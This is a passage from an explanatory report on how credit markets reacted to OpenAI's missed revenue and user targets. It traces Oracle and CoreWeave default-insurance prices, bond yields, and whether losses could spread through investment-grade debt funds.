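December's reaction followed a similar one on 28 April, when debt linked to data centres fell after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and sales. Treasury & Risk (2026) reports that Oracle's bonds fell across all maturities and that notes from CoreWeave and SoftBank were among the biggest decliners in the market for riskier company debt. At the time, SoftBank was trying to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares.

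The February figures are much harder to use in this way, partly because Oracle's shares had already fallen sharply before 20 February. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that they had dropped almost 12% in five days and lost more than half their value since September, as investors worried about the debt Oracle was taking on to build data centres for OpenAI. A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it moves only when news differs from those expectations.

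The February news also gave investors reasons both to buy and to sell shares in suppliers such as Oracle. Planned spending of $600 billion instead of $1.4 trillion suggested that OpenAI would buy less, although the new figure covered a shorter period. The smaller plan also made OpenAI more likely to pay its bills.

The reports of a $70 billion run rate in September and the correction to about $50 billion on 8 October look like a better test, since the correction reversed most of the good news. A week after the correction, DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying protection against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. The timing fits a reaction to OpenAI's lower figure, but a week is a long time in these markets, and both companies had enough debt of their own to worry a lender.

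### Default insurance and bonds

They were buying credit default swaps, contracts in which an investor pays a yearly fee and is compensated if a borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 385 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years costs about $385,000 a year.

| Date | Oracle, five-year default insurance |
|---|---|
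| 11 December 2025 | 139 basis points |
| 27 March 2026 | 198.18 |
| 17 July 2026 | 198.23 |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 |
| 4 December 2026 | 384.87 |

Cooper, writing for Reuters, called the first of these the highest price since at least September 2020. Zhao at Wallstreetcn reported the March and July figures, and the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported the November price and the December record. The figures come from more than one data provider, so small differences between them mean little.

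The fee nearly doubled between July and December. It rose by 21 basis points on 4 December, only about a ninth of the increase since mid-July. The rest came before the Journal's report, so OpenAI's stalled revenue added to a loss of confidence that was already large.

July's record had other causes. Zhao mentions a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, and Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) explains that cheap Chinese models made traders reconsider how profitable renting out computing would be. The rating agency S&P had also just cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest grade above junk. According to a Wallstreetcn headline about the downgrade, S&P named OpenAI as a credit risk.

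Dividing the fee by 0.6 gives a rough yearly probability of default, on the usual assumption that lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default. For Oracle in December, that was 6.4%, or about 27% over five years.

This is too high to use as a forecast, because sellers of the insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the expected loss. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) describes traders using insurance on Oracle's debt as their preferred way to hedge, or bet against, the AI boom in general. When they become more worried about AI, the fee rises even if nothing has changed at Oracle.

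CoreWeave's borrowing costs fell before they rose sharply. Investors were so keen in April that the company sold an extra $1 billion of bonds without the usual promotional meetings, The Information reported. The price of its debt fell after the report on OpenAI at the end of that month, but the fall didn't last. In June, a developer building a data centre for CoreWeave paid 7% on new bonds, down from 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026).

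The yield on bonds that CoreWeave itself issued in June rose from 9.675% to about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites CNBC as reporting that a bond due in 2032, which pays 9.625% interest, yielded more than 16% in early November. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and at 16% a bond like this sells for about 77 cents per dollar owed. CNBC linked the rise to new political obstacles for data centres, not to OpenAI's sales.

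The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default followed a similar course, peaking above 1,140 basis points in the week of 15 October. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) quotes an S&P analyst's view that 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress. Prior (2026), on the website Foreign Policy Journal, reports a record of 1,314 on 25 November and a 68% risk of default. The simple formula gives 67% over five years, but it overstates the risk, as it does for Oracle.

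Higher yields make new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave, but they don't raise the interest on bonds it has already sold. Borrowing $10 billion at 15% instead of 10% would cost another $500 million a year, about four times its adjusted operating profit in the second quarter.

### Whether the trouble could spread

The Bank of England has warned that the growing links between AI companies and credit markets could spread problems to the rest of the financial system. If AI shares fell sharply, companies that had borrowed to build data centres could struggle to repay, and the banks and funds that lent to them would lose money too.

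The Bank's warning concerns AI investment in general. It applies to OpenAI's plan because Oracle and CoreWeave borrow to build for OpenAI. But the Bank was not forecasting OpenAI's revenue, and its warning would apply even if OpenAI met every target and some other large borrower failed. The warning is therefore better evidence about the consequences of a shortfall than about its likelihood.

Trading on 4 December gives some support to the view that losses would stay within the AI industry. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and London's FTSE 100, which contains few technology companies, rose 0.5% to a record. Kathleen Brooks, research director at the broker XTB, said investors were moving into safer businesses such as Walmart as they "look beyond tech". By her account, they were switching between shares rather than leaving the stock market.

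Wealth Professional's *Oracle’s race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line* reports that Jordan Chalfin and Michael Pugh of the research firm CreditSights called Oracle's $248 billion of lease commitments a "bombshell" and noted that its debt already traded like junk, but still saw an attractive long-term opportunity in the debt. If they are right, Oracle's lenders were demanding more compensation than the risk justified. Default insurance on Oracle has become far more expensive since they made the argument about a year ago, so anyone who followed it then has probably had a poor year. They could still be right, because investors who hold the bonds to maturity will be repaid in full as long as Oracle doesn't default.

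Neither argument fully addresses the Bank of England's warning, because the danger it describes would come through debt, and a single day of falling share prices is a poor test of that risk. The most likely test is Oracle. According to Zhao, it has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade American company debt, more than any other company outside finance. If rating agencies cut Oracle to junk, the bonds would leave the index, and many funds that hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell them. Savers who had never bought shares in an AI company would then bear some of the losses, and other companies could find it harder to borrow from the same funds.
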